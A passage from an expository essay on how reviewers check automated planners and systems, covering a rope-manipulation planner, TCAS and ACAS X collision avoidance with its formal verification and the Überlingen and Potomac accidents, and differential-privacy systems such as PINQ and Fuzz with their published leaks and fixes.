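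The learned model also contained errors. It gave the robot a 4 per cent chance of flipping the light switch by driving across the room, because compressed sensor data from a single trial had seemed to show this. A more instructive weakness is that it had no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard". The symbol would have been redundant in training, where a bottle that was in neither the cooler nor the gripper was always in the cupboard. If a person carried the bottle out of the room, the model would still represent it as being in the cupboard. The symbols are sufficient for the robot's own skills in the room where it learned them, but they do not account for other agents' actions. A later paper, *Learning Portable Representations*, makes the related criticism that the learned symbols do not carry over to a new task.

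### Learning where a simple model holds

Both approaches choose the actions first and then find a model that is valid for them. In *Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model for Planning*, McConachie, Power and colleagues (2020) instead start with a convenient but faulty model and learn which actions it predicts well. Their main example is a robot that moves a rope. Planning with an accurate rope simulation can take hours, so the planner treats the rope as an elastic band that can shrink to any length. Because such a band never has slack, the planner can't predict when the slack in a real rope will catch on a hook.

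The researchers had the planner make plans with the elastic-band model, carried them out, and compared each step with the prediction. A step counts as reliable if the predicted and actual states were close both before and after it. If the states had already diverged before the step, it can't be scored properly, so it counts as unreliable as a precaution. A classifier trained on these labels then steers the planner away from doubtful steps. This significantly raised the success rate in simulations with hooks, and the researchers also tested the method on a real robot that moved a rope near an engine.

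This takes less work than a funnel library and gives up less capability, since it forbids no action outright. But it gives no guarantee, because the classifier receives only the simplified state and some failures depend on what the simplification removed. McConachie and colleagues give the example of a car whose model records its position but not its speed. Given the same position and command, a slow car turns in time and a fast one hits an obstacle. The training data then contain both labels for what looks like the same step, and no classifier can distinguish the two cases from the simplified state.

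The planner can also overrule the classifier. It accepts a step labelled unreliable with probability e^(−kp), where p is the classifier's measured accuracy and k is a constant set by the designer. With k = 3 and an accuracy of 90 per cent, about 7 per cent of the rejected steps get through. At an accuracy of 60 per cent, about 17 per cent do, so the planner overrules a less accurate classifier more often. This makes sense for a planner that must not miss the only route to its goal, and the setup assumes a controller that halts before a collision, so a mistake leaves the robot stuck but does no damage. A reviewer responsible for safety would instead reject every step labelled unreliable. The reviewer would still have no bound on the errors among the steps labelled reliable, and a planner that searches only among those steps will find some that are mislabelled.

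## Aircraft collision avoidance: a short list of commands to pilots

An airliner's collision avoidance system has to rely on a person to carry out a manoeuvre, whereas a robot's controller does so the same way each time, apart from disturbances. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio to find their distance, bearing and altitude. If one comes too close, the crew first hears a *traffic advisory* ("Traffic, traffic"), a prompt to look for it. If the danger grows, they hear a *resolution advisory*, such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend". When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate their commands to increase the separation. US rules require the system on turbine-powered airliners above 33,000 pounds.

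TCAS II's resolution advisories are its action vocabulary. They concern only vertical speed, never turns. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has led the development of a successor to TCAS II, ACAS X, whose list is just as narrow. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) lists 16 commands, each of which sets a floor or a ceiling on vertical speed, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not climb". Another message, "clear of conflict", means that the pilot needn't do anything.

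Engineers review the system's commands before it enters service, because nobody has time to review one in the 25 seconds before two aircraft meet. They check which commands the system would issue in different situations, using a simple model of what a pilot does on hearing each command.

### The assumed response

In that model, the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds, accelerates up or down at 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) or more until the aircraft reaches the commanded vertical speed, and then maintains at least that speed. For the four commands that only strengthen an earlier one, the model assumes a response within 3 seconds and an acceleration of a third of g, because the pilot is already alert.

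Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives a command to climb at speed v. If the pilot waits d seconds and then accelerates at a, the height gained T seconds after the command is

h = v(T − d) − v²/(2a),

provided the aircraft has reached v by then. The last term is the height lost because the climb takes time to build up. A climb of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, and 0.25 g is about 8.04 feet per second squared, so the aircraft needs 3.1 seconds to reach the commanded speed and loses 39 feet in doing so. The warning time depends on altitude. In a US Army aircraft manual, *TM 1-1510-225-10*, it is 25 seconds between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, 15 seconds in the lowest band and 35 seconds above 20,000 feet. With 25 seconds and a 5-second delay, the gain is 25 × 20 − 39 = 461 feet.

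The last column of the table adds a second aircraft that starts at the same height and, also after 5 seconds, correctly follows a command to descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

| Response to "climb" | Height change after 25 s | Vertical gap to the other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs after 5 s | +461 ft | 922 ft |
| Climbs after 10 s | +336 ft | 797 ft |
| None | 0 ft | 461 ft |
| Descends after 5 s | −461 ft | 0 ft |

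Designers count a *near mid-air collision* when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each second a pilot delays reduces the vertical gap by 25 feet, which the plan can tolerate. If one pilot ignores the command, the gap is still comfortable as long as the other obeys, but a pilot who does the opposite of the command cancels out the other aircraft's escape.

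### How ACAS X chooses a command

TCAS II picks its commands by rules that engineers wrote, while ACAS X uses a table that a computer calculated in advance by solving a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state, the chosen action and chance. The state consists of the aircraft's relative position and speeds, the command already in force, and whether the pilot seems to be following it. The model assigns probabilities to how each aircraft may climb, descend or turn, with or without a command. The designers attach a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each command, because pilots dislike interruptions. *Dynamic programming* then works backwards from the end of an encounter to calculate an expected score for every action in every state.

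Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and a command carries a penalty of 10 (both figures are invented). If the chance of a near collision is 1 in 2,000 without a command and 1 in 10,000 with one, the expected penalty is 5 points without a command and 1 + 10 = 11 with one, so the system issues no command. If the chances later rise to 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty is 50 without a command and 10 + 10 = 20 with one, so the system issues the command.

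In flight, the computer looks up the nearest table entries once a second, interpolates between them and chooses the action with the best score. It also corrects for factors the table leaves out, such as the ground and coordination with another equipped aircraft.

Because the table exists before take-off, engineers can inspect every choice in it. But its size makes this difficult, since it covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of states, and no human rule explains why one entry is a command to climb and the next is no command. In their first paper on the problem, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X*, Jeannin's team judged a direct proof about the table intractable.

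### Proving where each command is safe

So they first set the table aside and worked out the positions from which each command would prevent a near collision. For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", they traced the lowest path the aircraft can take if the pilot meets the minimum requirements, which is a parabola while the climb builds up and then a straight line. The command is safe if, at every future moment, the other aircraft is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below that path. Height above the path never counts as safe separation for this command, because the pilot may climb faster than the minimum and get closer to an aircraft above.

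The result depends heavily on what the pilot does before responding. To cover the worst case, Jeannin and colleagues assume that the pilot may accelerate up or down at up to a third of g during the delay. In the example above, a pilot who accelerated downwards at that rate for the full 5 seconds would be 134 feet lower and sinking at about 3,200 feet per minute before starting to climb. After 25 seconds the aircraft would still be 18 feet below its starting height. The command therefore fails the test against an intruder at the same height, even though it gains 461 feet if the pilot flies steadily during the delay. With a 3-second delay, the aircraft gains about 299 feet in the worst case, and the command passes.

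The team wrote each safe region in two ways. One version quantifies over all future times, which suits a proof. The other gives the region's boundary by formulas in the present positions and speeds, which suits a computer that has to check billions of cases. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that the versions are equivalent and that no near collision can occur while every command comes from its safe region, however often the commands change. A simple calculation from present positions and speeds is therefore enough to rule out a near collision across infinitely many possible futures. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses this result to show how a proof using one version of the region carries over to the other.

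The theorem also assumes that the system knows all positions and speeds exactly, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder never changes its vertical speed. The last assumption excludes an intruder that is following its own collision avoidance system. Jeannin and colleagues defend the simplification on the grounds that most planes fly straight most of the time. A later proof, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), treats the encounter as a game instead.

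### Comparing the table with the proofs

Jeannin and colleagues then checked each entry in the table against these regions. An entry counted as a *counterexample* if its command failed the safety test and another available command would have passed. Assuming a 3-second delay, they found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent of all entries. The other 97.7 per cent include states from which no command passes the test, so they cannot all be called safe.

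*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, the longer follow-up by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), reports a higher proportion of counterexamples. The team limited this check to the roughly 196 billion states with no command yet in force and again found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8 per cent of the states checked. In another 10 to 13 billion states, no command passed.

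One counterexample in *Formal Verification of ACAS X* is easy to follow by hand. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they pass after about 22 seconds. If both carry on, they reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 feet apart horizontally, and have more than 1,000 feet of vertical separation when they pass. But the table's command is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once gains another 155 feet and levels off. The intruder has descended 1,111 feet by the time they pass, which puts it about 66 feet below the levelled aircraft. The command creates a near collision, mainly because the table's estimate of when the two would pass was inaccurate. The developers, who had also found a similar case by simulation, began improving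 that estimate.

Many counterexamples are less alarming because ACAS X would correct its first command a few seconds later. The basic proof assumes that the pilot follows a command forever unless a new one is safe too, so it rejects a gentle first command that the system would later strengthen. In the follow-up, the team defined *safeable* commands, which need not be safe on their own but leave time for a safe second command. They tested 16 combinations of delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. Depending on the combination, between 32 million and 899 million entries failed, at most 0.14 per cent of the table.

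These failures are more serious because, after the first command, no later one can reliably prevent a near collision. In one of them, an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. The table's command is to maintain the descent. The fastest descent any command can call for is 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to escape the intruder. If the pilot had been told "do not descend", the intruder could have passed below.

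The follow-up calls the comparison a thorough test but not a verification of ACAS X. The comparison covers only the table's grid points, and interpolation can make a command the best choice in the middle of a cell even if it is not the best at any corner. It also omits sensor errors and the corrections for ground and coordination. One repair the team discussed with the developers would check the chosen command against its safe region in flight and replace the command if it failed the check. This check would serve as an onboard reviewer, simple enough to run in the one second between commands.

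### Überlingen: when one pilot does the opposite

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation. TCAS had commanded the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb, and together the two commands would have separated the aircraft.

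But within a few seconds the air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. One of them pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They descended, and so did the Boeing. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, which quotes the investigation, gives the Boeing's rate of descent as about 2,600 feet per minute after its TCAS issued a command to descend faster. Thirteen seconds before the collision, the Boeing's crew reported their "TCAS descent" by radio. Eight seconds before it, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

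This is the last row of the earlier table. The reviewer's model included two aircraft and two pilots who would obey TCAS, but it left out the controller, who did not know what TCAS had ordered. Every TCAS command was on the permitted list and was right if the other crew obeyed theirs. Once the Tupolev was descending, the Boeing's crew made things worse by obeying TCAS.

The collision had causes beyond one crew's disobedience. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators found the international rules on how pilots should react to these commands ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently. The investigators also criticised the controller's employer, Skyguide, for its training and safety management. The model assumed that pilots would obey the commands, but their obedience depended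 on these ambiguous rules.

One fix is to make pilots' compliance more reliable, and the FAA now considers that a resolution advisory generally requires immediate compliance. The other is to rely less on compliance by letting the system reverse a command when the other aircraft moves the wrong way. *TCAS II version 7.1* reports cases in which version 7.0 failed to reverse a command while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. This could happen if one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS, or if one aircraft had no TCAS. Flight Safety Foundation describes the logic that version 7.1 added for such a "vertical chase".

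### From "adjust" to "level off"

A pilot who intends to obey a command can also do the opposite by mistake. In version 7.0, the command to reduce a climb or a descent was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". Monitoring in Europe found many cases where pilots increased their vertical speed instead. The phrase gave no direction, so pilots had to get it from the coloured arcs on the vertical speed display, under stress and within a few seconds.

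Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute towards another in level flight 1,000 feet above, with 25 seconds to closest approach. A pilot who is told to level off and does so after 5 seconds passes 836 feet below the other aircraft. One who misunderstands the command and increases the climb to 2,500 feet per minute passes 59 feet below it, which is a near collision. A pilot who never heard the command and kept climbing at the original rate would pass 375 feet below.

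Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". The older version 6.04a used "Reduce climb" or "Reduce descent", according to a Flight Safety Foundation comparison of the versions. Version 7.0 merged these into one phrase, which kept the list of commands short but removed the word that told the pilot what to do. "Level off" is just as short, and it gives the pilot a single target, zero vertical speed, whether the aircraft is climbing or descending.

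The mathematics of the command correctly predicted what a reduced climb would do. The error was in the step from the spoken words to the pilot's action, so it took recordings of what pilots did to find it, and a proof about climb rates could not have revealed it.

### Unnecessary alerts

TCAS II also commands unnecessary manoeuvres, because it extrapolates an aircraft's current climb or descent without using the altitude at which the controller has told the crew to level off. For example, an aircraft might be climbing at 2,400 feet per minute towards another in level flight 1,400 feet above it, with instructions to level off 1,000 feet below the other. TCAS projects that the climbing aircraft will gain 1,000 feet in 25 seconds, leaving a gap of only 400 feet, when the actual gap would be 1,000 feet.

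Such false alarms are common enough that the FAA lists them among the system's known incompatibilities with air traffic control. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), adds that TCAS often issues commands when pilots keep apart by sight, because it doesn't allow for the smaller distances that are normal then. Pilots and controllers often consider these commands nuisance alerts.

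ACAS X was partly a response to this problem. The NTSB cites generalised FAA safety studies in which ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20 per cent over TCAS II and cut the overall rate of alerts by 65 per cent. The 65 per cent figure covers all alerts, not just nuisance alerts. But if ACAS Xa is also safer, most of the alerts it removed can't have been helping much.

### No commands near the ground

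The designers of TCAS II dealt with some nuisance alerts by disabling certain commands at low altitude. Below about 1,450 feet above the ground, the system no longer orders a faster descent, and below about 1,100 feet it orders no descent at all, because a descent that avoids another aircraft may hit the ground. But below 900 feet when descending, or 1,100 feet when climbing, it gives no resolution advisories, not even to climb.

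The altitude limits were set because aircraft waiting on the ground to depart used to set off commands in aircraft that were coming in to land. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can prevent many of these alerts without silencing the system, but the NTSB notes that the limits "were never adjusted".

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines CRJ700 airliner on approach to Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The airliner carried TCAS II. Its crew heard "Traffic, traffic" 19.2 seconds before the collision, when they were about 450 feet above the ground and just over a nautical mile from the helicopter, but they never received a command to climb. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*,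 a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wagner (2026) concludes that TCAS "worked as designed".

The traffic advisory was little help. The airline's manual required crews to look for the other aircraft and did not allow them to manoeuvre on the advisory alone. Both pilots were busy with a visually demanding turn towards the runway. The helicopter was directly ahead, barely moved in their field of view, and for the next 9 seconds was probably indistinguishable from the city lights behind it. According to the flight recorder, they pulled back on the controls about one second before impact. Many of the PSA pilots whom investigators interviewed did not know the altitude below which TCAS stops giving commands, so they might have taken the lack of a command to mean that no manoeuvre was necessary.

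By the earlier formula, a climb command from level flight with 15 seconds' warning and a 5-second delay still gains 211 feet. An airliner descending to land would gain less, so this is only a rough indication that a command at low altitude can work. The NTSB's investigators ran simulations based on the accident. Wagner reports three results:

- ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier than TCAS II.
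- When the investigators also lowered the limit for commands to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 per cent.
- A development version of ACAS Xr, the variant for helicopters, cut the risk by more than 50 per cent without any change to the airliner's TCAS II limits.

Most of the benefit for the airliner thus depends on the lower limit. ACAS Xa currently has the same limits as TCAS II, so installing it alone would have given this crew an earlier warning but still no command. The simulations also cover only one kind of encounter, and they don't show how many unnecessary commands a 300-foot limit would produce at busy airports.

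Collision avoidance is a last resort, and the NTSB put more weight on earlier failures, including the design of the helicopter routes and heavy reliance on pilots to keep apart by sight. One of these failures also involved a restriction with too little margin. The helicopter's route had a ceiling of 200 feet, but the permitted errors in its altimeter system could add up to more than 100 feet. The crew probably saw an altitude about 100 feet too low and believed they were under the ceiling. Investigators analysed 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route and found that 260 had exceeded the ceiling at some point. The Army has since told pilots of helicopters with external fuel-tank supports, which increase the altimeter error, to stay 50 feet below any maximum altitude, half the discrepancy in the accident helicopter's data.

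In a letter of 17 February 2026, the NTSB (2026) asks the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft that now need TCAS and to have existing ones refitted. It also wants ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the busiest controlled airspace once the standard is ready. It recommends that the FAA first evaluate whether lowering the altitude limits in ACAS Xa is feasible, and require the lower limits only if the evaluation finds them safe. The technical standard for ACAS Xa has been complete since 2018, but hardware for the CRJ fleet was still unavailable when the NTSB published its report.

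## Private database queries: one number that tracks every permitted plan

Someone who queries a confidential database may be looking for situations that the system handles badly, unlike the crews in the TCAS accidents. A hospital may want to let outside researchers study its records, but one of them might be trying to learn about a particular patient.

Removing names from a database doesn't stop someone from learning private facts about a person in it. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure that birth date, gender and postal code together uniquely identify 87 per cent of the US population. Answering only questions about totals doesn't prevent the problem either. Someone who knows the age of every patient except John Doe can ask how many patients are over 40 and work out from the answer whether he is.

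*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the answers, usually by adding random noise to them. A randomised computation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases A and B that differ by one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(A) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(B) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) is the *privacy loss*, and a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing a record can make any outcome at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. S can be any set of outputs, including those that would lead a newspaper to print a patient's name. The guarantee means that such a story would have been almost as likely if the patient's record had not been in the database. It doesn't make the story unlikely, as McSherry (2009) points out in *Privacy Integrated Queries*.

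### What each operator costs

McSherry's system, PINQ, lets an untrusted analyst query a database in a language much like SQL without seeing any records. The analyst is the planner, and the plan is a sequence of queries. The language has two kinds of operator: *transformations*, which select or rearrange records but reveal nothing, and *aggregations*, which release a noisy number. PINQ is the reviewer and decides whether each aggregation may run.

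The simplest aggregation is a noisy count. One record changes the true count by at most 1, so the count has a *sensitivity* of 1. PINQ adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from its centre. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the true count is 108 with John Doe's record and 107 without it. The density at an answer of 120 is proportional to e^(−1.2) with the record and e^(−1.3) without it, a ratio of e^0.1. No other answer gives a larger ratio, so the noisy count is 0.1-differentially private.

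An analyst usually transforms the data before counting. McSherry calls a transformation *c-stable* if adding or removing one input record changes at most c records of its output. A noisy count of that output at ε then causes a privacy loss of up to c × ε for the original database.

| Transformation | What it does | c |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Keeps the records that meet a condition | 1 |
| Select | Turns each record into one new record | 1 |
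| GroupBy | Collects records that share a key, such as an address | 2 |
| Join (restricted) | Matches groups from two tables by key | 2 |

GroupBy has a c of 2 because an extra record can change an existing group, which counts as removing the old group and adding a new one. To estimate how many users searched for "cricket", an analyst splits each line of a search log into fields, keeps the lines with that word, groups them by internet address and requests a noisy count at 0.1. Splitting and filtering each have a c of 1, so the query uses 1 × 1 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 of the privacy budget.

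PINQ calculates this figure from the operators alone, regardless of the condition in Where, the analyst's reason for choosing it, or what the records mean. In one of McSherry's examples, an analyst's program maps where people search for "cricket", using an algorithm that the data's owner may not understand. The owner doesn't need to understand it, because the program only reaches the data through PINQ. The prototype took 613 lines of code, so the trusted base is small, although PINQ also relies on the database engine beneath it.

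### Why the costs add up

For a sequence of queries, the reviewer keeps a running total, much like the one used to keep the power line below 100 megawatts. The owner sets a *privacy budget*, and PINQ refuses any aggregation that would push the total over this budget.

Suppose an analyst asks three questions at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and receives the answers r₁, r₂ and r₃. The probability of these answers from database A is

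Pr[r₁ from A] × Pr[r₂ from A, given r₁] × Pr[r₃ from A, given r₁ and r₂].

The factors for A are at most e^0.1, e^0.2 and e^0.3 times the corresponding factors for B, respectively, so their product is at most e^(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = e^0.6 times as large. Adding these probabilities over any set of answers preserves the bound, so one person's record makes no outcome more than about 1.82 times as likely, a result called *sequential composition*.

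The argument also holds if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose the analyst asks about diabetes if r₁ is above 100 and about asthma otherwise. One extra record may make the diabetes question slightly more likely, but the first factor already accounts for that. The analyst knows nothing about the data except the earlier answers, so once r₁ is fixed, the second question is the same whether the database is A or B, and that question has its own guarantee.

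A planner that searches for the reviewer's mistakes gains nothing by trying more plans, provided that each operator works as the mathematics describes. The reviewer's model leaves out almost everything about the data and predicts only an upper limit on the privacy loss, which is enough to answer the reviewer's question.

The budget also has to cover everyone who might share answers. Two analysts with budgets of 0.6 each can together reach 1.2, which allows a factor of 3.3. The guarantee is per record, so it is weaker for a person with many records. For someone with 50 lines in a search log, a query with a privacy loss of 0.2 has a bound of e^10, or about 22,000, which is too large to give useful protection.

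### Code inside the permitted operators

PINQ lets analysts supply their own code for some operators, such as the condition in Where. The database runs this code on every record before adding noise. McSherry recognised that such code might leak information and built in a step to restrict it, but said PINQ's guarantees held for analysts who use it as intended. The download page also warned that the prototype was not secure.

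Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan (2011), in *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, showed that malicious code could leak information from the prototype in three ways:

- **Running time.** The code can take much longer when it meets a particular person's record. The answer may be the same in every case, but the delay reveals whether the record is there.
- **Shared state.** The code can store a value when it meets that record and change its result for all later records. One person then affects the total by far more than the sensitivity allows.
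- **The budget.** The code can start an extra query when it meets that record, so the remaining budget shows whether it did.

In the third case, the leak comes from the reviewer's accounting. A second system, Airavat, had a similar flaw. It cancelled a query if the analyst's code tried to change shared state, but the analyst could see the cancellation and infer that the code had found the record. Airavat's designers argued that timing could leak information only slowly. Haeberlen and colleagues accept this for analysts who are merely careless, but one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about John Doe.

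They built a system called Fuzz to close these channels. Its language has no operation that changes shared state, which removes the second channel. Its type checker works out the privacy cost from the program's text before the program runs, so the deduction can't depend on the data. (Type checkers also block unwanted data flows in some programs that LLM agents write.)

Leaks through running time were harder to fix. A plain time limit still lets code send a signal by finishing early, or by filling memory so that later steps run slowly. Fuzz therefore gives the analyst's code the same fixed time on every record. If the code finishes early, Fuzz waits until the time is up. If it takes too long, Fuzz stops it, clears the memory it used and substitutes a default value the analyst chose beforehand. The default doesn't create a new leak, because John Doe's record can only affect whether his own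 step times out, and the bound on privacy loss already allows for any permitted value from that step. The total time does reveal the size of the database, so Fuzz treats the size as public.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested five malicious queries. On an ordinary runtime, the total time for four of them differed by more than a second depending on whether a certain record was present. On Fuzz, the difference was less than a microsecond for all five, too small to measure reliably even on the same machine.

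On databases of 10,000 rows, three ordinary analyses took 2.5 to 6.8 times as long with Fuzz's protection as without it, and the slowest took 12.7 seconds. Most of the extra time was waiting, because every step has to last as long as the slowest legitimate one. The slowest analysis also sorted records into three clusters, and Fuzz padded each one to the size of the whole database to hide how many records the cluster held.

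These results assume a dedicated machine and an analyst who can only reach it over a network. Even so, Fuzz did not close the timing channel completely, because it fixed the running time of the analyst's code but not of its own arithmetic. Other researchers later found that processors handle some floating-point numbers more slowly than others, so values returned by the analyst's code could change how long Fuzz's calculations took.

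### Noise that doesn't match the mathematics

Another flaw required no malicious code. The proof for the noisy count assumes that the noise can be any real number, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) illustrates the problem with a simple example in which the noise is always an even whole number. An analyst could then tell whether the true count is 107 or 108 by checking whether the answer is odd or even, however large the noise is.

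Floating-point noise has a subtler version of this defect. The usual method draws a random number between 0 and 1, takes its logarithm and multiplies by a constant. Rounding makes some noise values impossible, so after the computer adds the true count, the answers that are impossible for a count of 107 differ from those that are impossible for 108. An answer that only one of the two databases could produce reveals which one was queried, so no value of ε satisfies the inequality.

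Mironov found that all four publicly available general-purpose systems were vulnerable, including PINQ and Fuzz. For a query with a nominal ε of one millionth, a single answer ruled out one of two neighbouring databases almost 40 per cent of the time. In a test against PINQ, he recovered a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries, while the recorded total ε stayed below one millionth. That total was correct for ideal noise but bore almost no relation to how much the queries revealed.

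Rounding the noise before adding it can make the privacy leak worse. If two true answers differ by less than the rounding step, their possible outputs never overlap, and one query is enough to tell them apart. Mironov's *snapping mechanism* instead adds the noise and then rounds the sum to a multiple of the smallest power of two that is at least the scale of the noise. It also limits the result to between −B and B. He proved that the mechanism is differentially private on a real computer, with a slightly larger ε, if the floating-point operations are accurate and the random numbers are good.

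For a count at ε = 0.1, the noise has a scale of 10, so the grid spacing is 16 and rounding moves an answer by at most 8. The typical error rises only from about 14 to about 15. With B set to one million, the extra privacy loss is about 2 parts in 10 billion. Mironov considers the computing overhead low.

A program can also get the sensitivity wrong. Mironov describes a sum of about a billion numbers in which changing one input by 1 should change the result by 1. If the computer adds them from left to right, rounding errors accumulate and the result changes by 129, so noise scaled for a sensitivity of 1 is far too small. A more careful summation method counteracts this, but the reviewer has to know which method the database uses.

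### Questions the language can't ask

The proof requires PINQ to restrict Join, which makes the operation less expressive. An ordinary join of patients with prescriptions produces one row per match, so a patient with 40 prescriptions produces 40 rows. Because one record can affect any number of rows, no fixed amount of noise would hide it. PINQ first groups both tables by patient and then matches the groups, so this patient contributes a single row. A count of the result gives the number of patients with prescriptions, not the number of prescriptions.

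This is enough for many tasks, such as looking up a location for each internet address. But PINQ also overestimates the privacy loss from some legitimate queries. If an analyst joins several tables one pair at a time, PINQ doubles its estimate at each join, although a single operator for the whole task would double it only once. Adding that operator would fix this, but somebody would first have to prove its stability and add it to the trusted base.

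Analysts also can't inspect individual records, for example to find out why a total looks odd. They can't get a useful answer to "Is John Doe over 40?", because the noise is much larger than the difference between yes and no. Multiplying the answer by 1,000 doesn't help, since it raises the sensitivity, and so the noise, by the same factor. The noise is meant to hide individuals, but it also hides small groups from honest analysts.

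McSherry published counts from real search logs that show this loss. Each one includes noise with a standard deviation of about 14.

| Search term | Users who searched once | Users who searched five times |
|---|---|---|
| google | 356,743 | 14,347 |
| cnn | 25,442 | 919 |
| baidu | 300 | 9 |

The noise is negligible for "google". For "baidu", it is about 5 per cent of the first count and larger than the last count, so the last count shows only that few users searched for "baidu" five times.

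The full release has 35 counts, and at 0.2 each they would use 7 under sequential composition, seven times the budget in McSherry's program. PINQ deducts only 0.2 for all of them, because the analyst used an operator called Partition to split the records into separate parts. Each record can fall into only one part, so the reviewer deducts the largest amount used by any part instead of the sum. Without Partition, fitting the 35 counts into a budget of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 99, and "Baidu" would be barely visible even among users who searched once.

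Haeberlen and colleagues also attach a single budget to the whole database, since analysts may pool their answers. Once users exhaust it, the owner can never answer another query from that data. A larger budget or noisier answers would postpone this, but the mathematics doesn't determine how much privacy loss is acceptable.

### Verified and audited libraries

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final advice on judging such systems, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). It is meant for organisations assessing a vendor's claims, for instance that nobody can ever re-identify a person in the data. In its announcement, NIST warns that small groups may need more noise and that there is no simple way to balance privacy with usefulness. In its slides on the 2023 draft, NIST also says that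 the noise can create or amplify bias against small groups, and that differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect the stored records if someone breaks into the server.

Flaws in the noise persisted after Mironov's paper. Tumult Labs' *Tiny bits matter* reports precision flaws in three open-source libraries, diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP, and notes that Mironov's approach avoids them. Another remedy is to use whole-number noise and exact arithmetic. But *Are We There Yet?* (2021) found that the time such implementations take to draw the noise reveals roughly how large it is. An observer who can measure that time can subtract much of the noise from the answer.

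De Medeiros and colleagues went further and proved their noise generators correct. Their library, SampCert, contains more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks proofs. The proofs cover both the composition rule, which most earlier verification tools assumed, and the code that draws whole-number noise. One way of running this code requires trusting only 57 additional lines of unverified C++, plus the operating system's source of random bytes.

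In tests, SampCert's verified code was more than twice as fast as an existing exact implementation of the same noise. The floating-point version in diffprivlib was faster when the noise was small, but its running time grew with the noise, while SampCert's stayed constant. The proofs made the code easier to optimise, because the researchers could switch between two methods after proving that both produce the same distribution.

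Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's noise generators in its differential privacy products, after translating them into Python through another verification language. It had not deployed SampCert's verified queries when the paper appeared, partly because its own query code was built into a highly optimised database. The proofs therefore cover the noise that Amazon's customers receive but not the code that calculates how much noise a query needs. They also don't cover running time, and de Medeiros and colleagues leave for future work a proof that running time leaks no information.

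*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, an audit from February 2026, shows what can go wrong in the unverified parts. It tested widely used open-source libraries, partly by running queries on neighbouring databases and checking whether the results differed by more than the declared sensitivity. It found errors in how libraries prepared data and applied parameters. For example, Synthcity's version of PrivBayes, a method that generates artificial records from real ones, has a parameter that sets how many columns each column may depend on. When this parameter equalled the total number of columns, the program added no noise.

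The audit also found an error in the other direction, which overstated the privacy loss. SmartNoise SQL, which answers database queries, was supposed to apply a tighter formula than simple addition to long sequences of queries, but an accounting mistake meant it never did. As a result, analysts ran out of budget sooner than necessary. Nobody's data leaked, which may be why the mistake was easy to miss.

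## Linux kernel extensions: programs a verifier must accept before they run

PINQ could keep its language small because analysts mostly want totals. Linux has a similar arrangement for people who want to change how the operating system behaves, but they have asked for far more. The *kernel* is the core of the operating system and controls the machine's memory and hardware, so an error in kernel code can crash the whole machine. *eBPF* lets users load small programs, called extensions, into a running kernel, for instance to filter network traffic or decide which program runs next. A programmer writes the extension in C or Rust, and a compiler translates it into a restricted set of instructions called bytecode. The kernel's *verifier* then examines the bytecode and rejects any extension it can't show to be safe.

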